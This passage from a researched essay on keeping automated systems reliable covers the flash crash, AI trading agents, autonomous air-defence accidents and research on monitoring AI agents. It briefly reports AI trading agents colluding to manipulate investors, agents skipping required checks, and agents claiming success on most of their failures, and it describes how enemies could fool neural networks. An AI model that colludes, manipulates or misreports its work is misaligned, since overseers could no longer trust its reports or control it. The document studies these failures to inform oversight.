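Another paper, Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* (2019), puts more of the blame on a break in the link between markets. Normally, if futures become cheaper than the shares they represent, traders buy the futures and sell the shares until the prices match. Menkveld and Yueshen offer what they call suggestive evidence that this trade broke down, so the fund company could sell only to buyers already in the futures market. They recommend watching the link between markets more closely as an early warning, in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*.

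Other researchers found signs of unusually one-sided trading hours before the crash. American prosecutors also charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader who had placed large orders he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. A large sale, a broken link between markets and false orders could all have contributed, each making the others more harmful.

The fund company could have made its program take account of the price, which is one of the lessons in the official report. But an inspector checking the other firms one by one might have found nothing wrong with any of them. In a market, the reliability condition must therefore apply to a combined organisation that includes the exchanges and their regulators, because no trading firm can see or stop all the others. An exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, but nobody has that kind of power in a war.

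### AI agents in the same market

Most financial firms still keep people in charge of their AI systems. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80 per cent of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out (Legal 500, *AI In Financial Services*, 2026). Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, does not expect this to last. She said that relying on a person to check every action by an agent "is unlikely to be realistic" (Seers, 2026).

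Central bankers worry in particular that agents at different firms will react to the same news in the same way. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's financial stability committee examined this risk in November 2026. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave a similar warning that month and added that agents acting for bank customers could speed up a bank run. Even if each firm keeps its agent within prudent limits, the firms could all sell at once.

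Whether agents behave alike may depend on how they learn. In *Ex Machina*, which Mint's *Recall Black Monday?* summarises, four economists simulated investors deciding whether to take their money out of a mutual fund. Some were Q-learning agents, which learn by trial and error which actions bring the best results. These agents tended to act together, and sometimes all withdrew when the fund's condition gave them no good reason to. Agents based on large language models did not do this, but they formed different beliefs about what the others would do, so some withdrew and others stayed, which made total withdrawals harder to predict.

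The simulation suggests that replacing people with AI does not necessarily lead to herding, but it covers only one simple decision, and real firms may train their agents on the same data or buy them from the same few suppliers. Using different suppliers may not prevent herding, since models from different companies tend to make some of the same mistakes in other tasks.

Some harmful behaviour makes money, so it would not trigger a loss limit. A firm that looks only for unexpected losses might regard an agent that behaves this way as its best trader. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein showing how AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's financial stability committee, also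 warned of collusion between trading agents, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

These findings come from models and simulations, so they show what could happen, not how likely it is. But they expose a gap in the tests that firms run under RTS 6. A firm that replays an old crisis can see how its agent responds to those prices, but not how other traders would respond to the agent. To see that, regulators would need to test many firms' agents together. The Bank of England has begun running simulations to look for herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The FCA also plans to extend its incident reporting rules to significant AI failures and near misses, which could reveal patterns that no single firm can see.

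Breeden has also raised the possibility of a market-wide kill switch, asking in a June 2026 speech quoted by Burges Salmon whether markets need safeguards that would limit or stop trading "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". It would be hard to determine quickly enough that AI was the cause. The official report on the flash crash took almost five months, and researchers still disagree with it. The CME's software could stop trading within seconds because it responded to prices, regardless of why they were falling. To stop only AI agents, exchanges would also have to know in advance which orders came from them.

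## Autonomous weapons: keeping control when an enemy interferes

Each side in a war can stop only its own weapons, whereas an exchange can halt trading for everyone. The enemy is also trying to make those weapons fail. Much of the evidence on how well people control autonomous weapons comes from two American air-defence systems, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot. Both can fire without a human order, and crews of both have shot down aircraft that posed no threat.

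### Who decides to fire

Scharre classifies weapons by what a person can still do once the machine has picked a target.

| Type of control | What the machine does | What a person can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous ("in the loop") | Waits for approval | Approve or refuse each attack | C-RAM, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds fired at American bases |
| Supervised autonomous ("on the loop") | Attacks unless somebody stops it | Intervene, if there is time | Patriot in automatic mode |
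| Fully autonomous ("out of the loop") | Attacks when nobody can intervene in time | Decide when and where to launch it | A drone that looks for new targets after losing contact with its operators |

The categories depend on who chooses the target. A homing missile steers itself, but it counts as semi-autonomous if a person chose its target.

A crew with the formal power to intervene may have little control in practice. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years of work on air defence as an engineering psychologist, and concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. American air-defence systems had to operate under "positive human control", but Hawley reports that nobody clearly defined the phrase, and that officials would say a system complied when it had little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

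### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The airliner flew its normal route, which led towards the ship, and did not answer radio warnings. The captain was convinced that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter and decided to fire about four minutes after it appeared on radar.

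Aegis, which links a ship's radar, computers and weapons, had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. Official investigators mainly blamed human error under stress. *Machine Failing* recounts a later reconstruction in which the software gave the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to an American plane that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen a descending plane. The crew may instead have mistaken the shrinking distance to the airliner for a falling altitude.

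In *Army of None*, Scharre argues that more automation might have saved the airliner. The crew had too much information to take in, whereas an automatic system with well-written rules should not have fired at an aircraft that was on a civilian route and transmitting an identification signal. Georgetown's CSET points out that the Navy trained its Aegis crews to put human judgement first. The accident shows that an organisation that distrusts its machines can still make a fatal mistake by ignoring a machine that is right.

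### How Aegis crews work now

Dietterich, citing Scharre's book, reports that the Navy adopted high-reliability practices on Aegis ships after the *Vincennes* accident. Scharre writes that crews refined their procedures and software after the accident and that experience with carriers and submarines influenced how the Navy runs Aegis, but he doesn't say when each practice began. Hawley told Scharre that the Navy spent heavily on learning how to use the system better and that its Aegis commanders are "absolutely paranoid" about a repeat.

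Scharre describes current practice, based on a visit to the Navy's training centre in Dahlgren, Virginia. Months before a deployment, a ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors write rules for how Aegis should treat each kind of threat. The rules might require human approval to fire at aircraft but allow automatic fire at cruise missiles, which give less warning. The captain approves the rules, and only the captain or an officer the captain has authorised in writing can activate them. When the ship arrives, the crew runs the rules with the weapons disabled to check whether anything in the area would make the ship fire by mistake.

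A physical key can also cut off the electricity needed to launch the missiles. In a simulation that Scharre watched, sailors fired manually in well under a minute. They then switched on the fully automatic setting but left the key off until their commander ordered them to turn it. The missiles launched a few seconds later, and an officer immediately turned the key off. In a final run, the crew destroyed their own missile in flight. The commander, Captain Pete Galluch, said he was comfortable sailing for months with no automatic rules active, as long as the rules were tested and ready.

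By 2018 the Navy had gone nearly thirty years without a similar accident. That is a good record for ships deployed all over the world, but most of them were operating in peacetime, so few crews faced anything like the confusion aboard the *Vincennes*.

### Patriot in 2003

The Army's system had its worst accidents during the American-led invasion of Iraq. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. Several safeguards failed:

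- **Classification.** The software took the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Cove, an Australian Army website, explains that the criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world. Testers had already seen the system make this mistake, but nobody had corrected it or included it in crew training.
- **Identification.** The aircraft's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment should have answered a coded signal from the battery. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that it had probably lost power, although it seemed to the crew to be working.
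- **Outside information.** The battery was operating "autonomously", which here means separately from the wider air-defence network, so it had little chance of learning from others that the aircraft was friendly.
- **Human approval.** The operators had about a minute to decide. They accepted the software's classification and fired, as their rules on self-defence allowed.

The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003*. Only one was a fault in the aircraft, and the others concerned the Patriot's criteria, rules, procedures and training, and the control of the airspace. A minister likewise stated that no single cause was to blame (Hansard, 2004).

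Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired at the battery and destroyed its radar, but nobody was hurt.

After the Tornado was lost, commanders left the system in automatic mode against ballistic missiles but put the launchers on standby, so that somebody could take a second look before anything fired. On 2 April this arrangement contributed to another death. The batteries had spread out along the road to Baghdad instead of in their usual pattern, and interference between their radars probably created a false track that looked like an incoming missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the system was in automatic mode and fired immediately.

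Two interceptors flew towards a missile that did not exist. Hawley believes their own sensors then found a nearby US Navy F/A-18, though Scharre's 2016 paper treats this as only a possibility. The aircraft was sending a friendly IFF signal, but this did not help because the Patriot wasn't aiming at an aircraft. The interceptors killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. An Army board recommended that the officer who had readied the launchers be reprimanded for not destroying the interceptors in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crew had done what the Army had trained them to do.

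The Air Force, which controlled the airspace, then forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This was a real use of halt authority, and the units did not fire again in the campaign. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so the order largely removed the defence against them, though luckily no more came.

### Two of eleven, or two in 41,000

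The Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of their eleven engagements were against their own side. *Army of None* and *Machine Failing* give 25 per cent, or three of twelve, because they include the incident in which an F-16 attacked a Patriot.

Coalition aircraft also flew 41,000 sorties, so the Patriots shot down about one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that with some 60 Patriot units deployed, there were millions of occasions when a unit could have mistaken a friendly aircraft for a threat, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen eventually.

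A pilot would want to know the risk per flight, while a crew about to fire would want to know how often such targets turn out to be friendly. The two figures differ so much because there were about 4,500 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. If software misread one sortie in 5,000, it would create about eight false targets, almost as many as the nine real ones. Accurate face recognition can produce mostly false alerts for the same reason.

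The Patriots' mission was to stop those nine missiles. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. A commander who had switched the system off on the first day would have saved three airmen but exposed ground troops to the missiles.

### How much organisation explains

Aegis and Patriot do similar work, but the Army and Navy used them very differently, as Scharre, Hawley and CSET all describe.

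| | Patriot in 2003 | Aegis as Scharre saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rules for automatic fire | Designers, years earlier | The ship's own crew, for each deployment |
| Usual setting | Automatic | No automatic rules active unless the captain expects a fight |
| Who made the decision | A 22-year-old lieutenant fresh from training, in the Tornado case | A captain, who in Galluch's case had 18 years of experience |
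| Training | Routine drills, with little practice in questioning the system | Continuous training that warns of equipment failures |
| Everyday experience | Mostly watching quiet screens | Regular use at sea |

The best evidence that organisation matters comes from comparing White's death with the Dahlgren simulation. In both, the system was in automatic mode, with much the same safeguard blocking its launchers. A track appeared, somebody removed the block, and the system fired. The Aegis crew knew that this would happen and treated turning the key to remove the block as a decision to fire. The officer in Iraq either did not know or had forgotten.

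The comparison cannot show how much of the difference in safety is due to organisation. Aegis also has more flexible software than Patriot, and no Aegis ship in Scharre's account had to operate under 41,000 friendly sorties in a month, as the Patriots did. The crew of the *Vincennes* belonged to the service with the better practices, yet they killed far more people than the Patriots did.

The Army has since found it hard to copy the Navy. It added checks before firing and taught crews to question the software, but Hawley reports that training is still too short and that operators move on before they become expert. In tests of new software, similar mistakes still occur when events do not go as planned. The Army also judges commanders partly by how many crews they have ready, which gives them a reason to avoid harder training. In 2017 Hawley still did not consider Patriot units high-reliability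 organisations.

### Why war strains the rule

High-reliability organisations learn by doing the same dangerous work every day. Armed forces spend most of their time at peace, so they get little practice at combat. An Aegis crew can test its rules against the ships and aircraft around it, but not against those it would meet in a battle. Hawley told Scharre that Patriot crews trained in a "sham environment" so undemanding that the Army overestimated their skill.

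War also adds an enemy who wants the system to fail. Managers at a nuclear plant may cut corners to save money, but nobody working there is trying to cause a meltdown. Scharre writes that an enemy could hack an autonomous weapon, feed it false data (spoofing), or learn how it behaves and exploit that without touching its software.

*Army of None* describes how researchers altered a photograph so slightly that people saw no difference, yet a neural network identified whatever it showed as an ostrich. Other pictures looked like static to people, but several networks identified the same objects in them with high confidence. An enemy who found such a weakness could therefore fool many copies of a model at once, and perhaps other models too.

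Enemy interference undermines any safety figure that assumes failures happen by chance. If a weapon misidentifies its target under a condition that occurs once in 10,000 encounters, testers may reasonably call it reliable. But an enemy who discovers the condition can create it every time. No number of random tests can measure that risk, so testers also need people who try to make the weapon fail.

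As Scharre puts it, war also has no arbiter to call "time out" for both sides. Even a direct line to the enemy may not help. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Soviet officers could have telephoned Washington to ask, but they would have had little reason to believe a denial.

Finally, high-reliability practices depend on people, who are absent while a fully autonomous weapon operates. They can still do useful work before the launch and after the mission, as a driverless taxi company's staff do before and after a journey. Waymo's record suggests that a machine need not be dangerous because people are absent at the critical moment. But Waymo has hundreds of millions of miles of experience on the streets where it operates, and few other road users try to trick its cars into a crash. A weapon in a new war would lack comparable experience of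 its surroundings and would face an enemy trying to deceive it.

In his book, Scharre credits high-reliability practices with keeping submarines and Aegis ships safe "at least during peacetime", and suggests that they might have prevented the Patriot accidents. But he thinks full autonomy requires a highly reliable machine, and that machine would also have to be predictable to its users, unpredictable to the enemy, and harmless when it failed. These aims conflict, because behaviour that users can predict is easier for an enemy to learn.

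### A person as fail-safe

Scharre recommends keeping a person in the loop wherever possible, even if the machine is better at hitting targets. He distinguishes three jobs for people: operating the weapon, judging whether an attack is morally justified, and acting as a fail-safe by stopping an attack that has gone wrong. Machines can increasingly take over the first, but he thinks the other two are much harder to automate.

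American airmen did all three in Serbia in April 1999. They had launched a guided weapon at what they believed was a radar site. Twelve seconds before impact, its camera showed what looked like a church steeple, and the officer guiding the weapon steered it into an empty field. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 ended safely because the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles. He correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

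A fail-safe also limits how often a mistake can recur. Suppose a weapon carries 16 missiles, can fire one every ten seconds, and begins to mistake friendly aircraft for enemies. If a person must approve each shot, one wrong approval causes one attack, and the person can reconsider before the next. If the weapon fires without approval and a supervisor takes a minute to recognise the fault and stop it, it would fire about six missiles. If nobody can intervene, it may fire all 16.

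The Patriot accidents are an obvious objection, since a person approved the attack on the Tornado and another released the launchers before White's death. Scharre answers that people stopped the system afterwards. A fully autonomous Patriot could not have detected that it had shot down a friendly aircraft, and might have shot down more. This is a good argument that human control limits the damage, but stopping the system afterwards does not prevent the first deaths. He therefore wants both training that makes operators exercise judgement and machine safeguards. C-RAM, for example, automatically blocks fire near friendly aircraft and requires a person to confirm each target.

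An enemy can remove the human fail-safe by jamming the radio link, so designers must decide in advance what a weapon does when it loses contact. Scharre sets out three options: the weapon can attack only targets that people have already approved, do the same but also defend itself with limited force, or look for new targets. He considers the last the most dangerous, and doubts that capable armed forces would often need it, because a person in a nearby vehicle could stay in contact with the weapon over a short-range link that is harder to jam.

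### When missiles arrive faster than people can respond

The case for automatic fire is strongest when many missiles arrive at once. Suppose ten will reach a ship within two minutes. If the crew can handle only one at a time and needs 40 seconds to approve and fire each shot, it can fire at three. A computer that takes five seconds per shot can fire at all ten in under a minute.

Galluch told Scharre that manual control works well against one or two threats, but that the ten or twelve people on watch could miss some if there were more. At least 30 countries had defences with a supervised automatic mode when Scharre wrote in 2016. Hawley criticises the Patriot but agrees that such a mode is necessary against a mass attack. He warns that operators who trust it too little could do harm by restraining it.

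Requiring human approval for every shot can therefore lead to the deaths of the people the system protects. But this argument applies mainly to automatic defences like those Scharre describes, which protect ships, vehicles and bases with people in them, fire at objects instead of people, and have operators close enough to switch them off by hand. He finds little military reason for autonomous weapons that hunt people, because foot soldiers move far too slowly for a few seconds of human thought to matter.

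Automatic fire adopted for a sound reason can be wrong for a different kind of attack. The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit. The Army kept using that mode against a handful of missiles in a crowded sky. The Defense Science Board thought it would suit a heavy missile attack but not the war the Patriots were in. To meet the reliability condition, an organisation needs to know when to turn automatic fire on and recognise when the reason for it has passed.

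### The people who wrote the software

No Patriot crew in Kuwait could have rewritten the criteria that led the system to classify a Tornado jet as a missile. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Machine Failing* that both sides of the dispute over normal accidents start too late, because they study how armed forces run a system after receiving it. One study of military aviation mishaps found that 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions affecting safety came at the concept stage.

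Ding blames the "waterfall" method of development. The armed forces set the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and its users test it only near the end, when their objections are expensive to act on. The result may be a confusing display, a weakness nobody noticed because the designers misunderstood how crews would work, or a known fault that it is too late to fix.

In 1991, for example, a Patriot air-defence battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Patriot's software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but they did not treat it as urgent because they did not expect crews to leave the system running that long.

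Ding examines four other cases:

- **The *Vincennes*.** Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor, RCA, wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. RCA left this out, so crews had to compare altitude readings themselves. Jaffe recalled that the Navy discussed the written requirements with RCA at one meeting of a few hours.
- **Patriot in 2003.** The contractor, Raytheon, had been modernising the software since 1985 and left most testing with users until the end. IFF failures had appeared in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed them.
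- **The USS *John S. McCain*.** In 2017 this destroyer hit an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Its touch-screen controls had confused the crew about who was steering. The Navy had not consulted its own specialists in how people use equipment, and sailors later said they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.
- **The Kabul airlift.** In 2021 the US Air Force used planning software from Kessel Run, its own software unit, to help evacuate more than 120,000 people. The program struggled with the number of flights, but developers in close contact with its users repaired it within 12 hours.

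His best evidence on the *Vincennes* comes from congressional auditors. They interviewed people about Aegis testing before the accident, so it could not have influenced them. They found that crews could often guess when a test attack was coming and from where. The Navy's 153-page investigation, by contrast, mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

The *McCain* collision also complicates the high-reliability view that experienced people should be free to depart from procedure. The ship's captain often ran the steering system in backup mode because he did not understand some of its automatic functions. This removed safeguards and helped cause the collision.

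Ding's study has some of the weaknesses that critics found in the Berkeley work. He looks at three accidents that followed waterfall development and one success that did not, all of them American. He does not examine waterfall projects that proved safe, or more flexible ones that failed. Aegis does not fit his theory well, because RCA developed it by the waterfall method and the Navy then ran it for decades without another such accident, though later upgrades may partly explain that record. Ding accepts that the Kabul software was tested on only one mission, and that its failure would have had milder consequences than a weapon's.

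Ding nevertheless argues persuasively that an assessor should not judge a weapon's crew alone. The Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, shows what a wider organisation could look like. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. It then began to inspect and test every part critical to safety, from design and manufacture through to repair. As of 2018 it had never lost a submarine certified under the programme, though submarines had improved in other ways too. The programme covers the builders as well as the crew, as Ding's argument would require. For an AI weapon, the wider organisation would include the company that trains the model, the officials who buy it and the people who report its mistakes back to the company.

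### Policy and the dispute of 2026

American policy does not require a person to approve every attack. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must review most new weapons that would choose their own targets, before development and again before use. Testing must show that such a weapon works against an enemy who adapts to it, which answers part of Scharre's concern. Supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the review. The directive also calls for training and clear controls, but "appropriate" is as hard for a regulator to measure as "positive human control" was.

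An international agreement could partly make up for the lack of an arbiter in war by settling in advance what each side's weapons may do. Government experts have discussed one for years in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, with a mandate to report to the treaty's review conference in 2026. They work by consensus, so any state can block a result.

In the war in Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links of each other's drones, which gives armies the reason for autonomy that Scharre foresaw. Some drones now carry software that keeps them on course for a target after the link fails. If an operator chose the target, the drone is still semi-autonomous by Scharre's definition, but nobody can call it off if a civilian comes into view. Other drones trail a long optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect, so the operator stays in control until impact.

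In February 2026 the Pentagon entered an open dispute with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its AI models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the best current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human control, though he did not rule out such weapons in future. The Pentagon replied that it should be free to use the models for any lawful purpose, and that a private company should not set limits on military operations. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged the decision in court.

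Ding's cases support taking a supplier's warning seriously, since RCA's engineer understood the weakness of the Aegis display before any crew used it in combat. They do not show that the supplier should make the final decision, because contractors also built the systems that failed. A company's refusal is also a weak form of halt authority, because the company can withhold only its own product. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon soon after Anthropic's talks broke down.

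## AI that watches the organisation and can halt it

A supplier can stop an operation by withholding its AI, but Dietterich also wants the AI to be able to stop one from inside the organisation. In his 2018 note, he describes AI as a working member of the organisation as well as something the organisation controls. It would monitor its own behaviour, its surroundings and the people it works with, and would halt operations if those people became careless. His workshop slides express several of these duties mathematically, which makes it easier to see what each would require.

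### Scoring surprise

A system can detect an anomaly only if it has first predicted what should happen. In Dietterich's slides, the system assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and updates these probabilities after each observation. It then chooses an action and predicts what it will observe next. The anomaly score of the next observation is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability. With natural logarithms, an observation with a probability of 1 in 2 scores 0.7, and one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 scores 9.2.

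Dietterich's example is a network of more than 500 weather stations in East and West Africa, where software has to detect broken sensors. Suppose a station reports 30 degrees in one reading out of ten, and 95 per cent humidity in one out of ten. Each value alone scores an unremarkable 2.3. But if hot air there is almost never that humid, the two together might have a probability of 1 in 10,000 and score 9.2. The software must then work out which sensor is faulty. If the temperature has followed its usual course, the humidity sensor is probably broken.

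A high score means an observation is improbable, not that it is dangerous. A station that took a reading every second would report that combination about nine times a day even with both sensors working. Software trained on years of tolerated faults will also predict them and give them low scores, much as NASA's staff got used to the waivers they signed.

### Near misses as a calculation

Dietterich also formally defines near misses. Suppose the system actually reached state s, with value U(s). The event was a near miss if a slight change to the state or action a few steps earlier would have led to a different state, s′, whose value U(s′) is far lower than U(s).

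*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) shows how small the difference between a crash and a safe landing can be. It identifies one state during a simulated lunar lander's descent as the cause of a crash. From a very similar state, slightly higher and closer to the middle of the pad, the lander had a 24 per cent chance of landing safely. If it had, the record would have shown only a successful landing.

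Real records contain only one outcome per event, so somebody has to model the others. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) uses a driving simulator, which can replay the same scene with a different action by the car. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) instead counts a near miss whenever the estimated probability of a crash passes a threshold but no crash follows, which gives analysts many more events to study. The relative error of an estimated rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of events, so it is about 32 per cent with 10 crashes and 3 per cent with 1,000 crashes and near misses. But the 3 per cent applies to the combined rate of crashes and near misses, which helps to predict crashes only if both have the same causes.

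For AI agents, a near miss can be simpler to define. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counts cases in which an agent reached the right result but skipped a check that the rules required, like a clerk who refunds a ticket without looking up whether the fare allows it. A test of results alone would miss these cases. In successful tasks, a standard agent skipped a required check before 25.4 per cent of its changes to airline records and 47.6 per cent of its changes to retail records. Guiding the agent through the whole procedure cut these rates to 15.6 and 34.7 per cent.

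### Planning for the worst few per cent

After a system detects a problem, it must still choose what to do, using a model of the world that may be wrong. Dietterich suggests planning by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst few per cent of outcomes. The example below compares two plans by their worst 5 per cent of outcomes.

| | Fast plan | Cautious plan |
|---|---|---|
| Usual cost | $10,000, in 98% of cases | $30,000, in 90% of cases |
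| Cost when things go badly | $1 million, in 2% of cases | $60,000, in 10% of cases |
| Average cost | $29,800 | $33,000 |
| Average of the worst 5% (CVaR) | $406,000 | $60,000 |

The fast plan is cheaper on average, but its worst 5 per cent includes every case that costs $1 million. A planner who uses CVaR would choose the cautious plan.

This also gives some protection against errors in the model. The 5 per cent CVaR equals the highest average cost a plan could have if any outcome were up to 20 times as likely as the model predicts. For the fast plan, that means a 40 per cent chance of losing $1 million. But if the model underestimates the chance of that loss by a factor of 100, at 0.02 per cent instead of 2 per cent, the fast plan's CVaR falls to about $14,000 and the planner chooses it. CVaR gives no protection against accidents that the model leaves out, such as Perrow's normal accidents.

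### Knowing when to ask for help

Dietterich wants each AI system to model its own skill and its operators' skills, so that it can send a case to the right person. The system must therefore estimate its own chance of success, which the language models tested so far do badly. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident and that several became more so as they worked through long tasks.

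*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents reviewed tasks after attempting them. Gemini estimated a success rate of 77 per cent, but the actual rate was 22 per cent. If Gemini could have passed the work to a person who succeeds 60 per cent of the time, comparing 77 with 60 would have led it to keep the work.

An organisation could measure this gap and correct for it. Barkan and colleagues found that most models could predict better than chance which tasks they would complete, so their estimates contain some information. But the correction needed differs between models. *Blind Spots* (2026) measured a gap of 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on the same tasks, and both gaps widened on a harder set.

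Agents also close cases they should refer to a person. In one test in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents that signal when they have finished reported success in 75.8 per cent of their failures. A person who received only referred cases would never see these failures.

### Five models and one mistake

Dietterich's recommendation to build AI from several different models helps only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose five models are each wrong 5 per cent of the time and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is

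10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or about 0.12 per cent.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation to promise very reliable business software. It assumes that different random seeds and sampling settings make the errors independent. If all five models always err together, the majority is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the other four models add nothing. Even a small overlap in their errors noticeably raises the majority's error rate.

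| Share of each model's errors that all five make together | Majority wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12% |
| One-fifth | 1.1% |
| Half | 2.5% |
| All | 5% |

Real models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so the problem may get worse as AI improves.

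*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) expresses the overlap as a number of independent votes. If the errors of *k* models have an average correlation of *r*, the models are worth *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) votes. Nine models from seven families had a correlation of 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, adding models could not raise the total above 2.6. Groups of people were roughly twice as independent. The models judged how two sentences were related, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But even where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result, with ten models worth 3.5 votes.

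Buying models from different companies does not reliably prevent shared errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from another model family shared no fewer errors than one from the same family. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a better way to choose models. They compressed the text of two models' answers together to measure how much structure the answers shared. Shared failure beyond chance was 48 per cent lower among the pairs whose answers differed most than among the most similar pairs. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether combining such models makes a system more reliable.

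A vote can also be worse than the best single model. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed every trio from 30 models and found that a majority vote beat the best member in only 10 per cent of them. This rose to 19 per cent when Kim chose the best member using separate questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time and the best model 90.5 per cent. But the average model scored only about 75 per cent, so an organisation that did not know which model was best would have gained from the vote.

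No method of choosing among the models' answers helps when all of them are wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 per cent). That was more than twice the rate he predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, so a safety case that relies on those correlations could badly underestimate the risk.

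Comparing several models' answers may be more useful for flagging possible errors than for choosing the right answer. In Kohli's main test, the nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions, and wrong on about 29 of those. On the other 681, the majority was wrong about 251 times. An organisation that had a person check every disagreement would have flagged 90 per cent of the errors, along with about 430 correct answers. Few organisations could check that many answers, but the models would disagree less often on an easier task.

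### Dietterich's grades, and what has changed

The undated slides grade AI systems working alone and teams of people and AI on four abilities.

| Ability | AI alone | People and AI | Dietterich's comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | A | C | Mature methods for AI alone; poor interfaces and communication in teams |
| Detecting anomalies and near misses | B | C | Complex data are difficult; people can give detectors feedback |
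| Explaining them | D | D | Only basic techniques |
| Improvising solutions | F | D | Some tools let people and software plan together |

The F is out of date, since agents built on language models now make their own plans and carry them out with a wide range of tools. The D for explanation also looks too low for systems that engineers can simulate. The method in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) finds which elements of a failed run would have to change to avoid the failure, then searches for a safe version by changing only those. Engineers can use this to decide what to repair, whereas an anomaly score shows only that an event was unusual.

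Dietterich gave the A for awareness to methods that track the state of a system engineers have already modelled, such as an aircraft. That grade does not carry over to the new agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In most of them, the record already contained evidence that should have stopped the run, but no agent used it. The agents detected an error in a third of the runs but never fully removed its effects. Because the sample includes only failures, it cannot show how often agents succeed, but it suggests that detecting an error and acting on it are separate skills.

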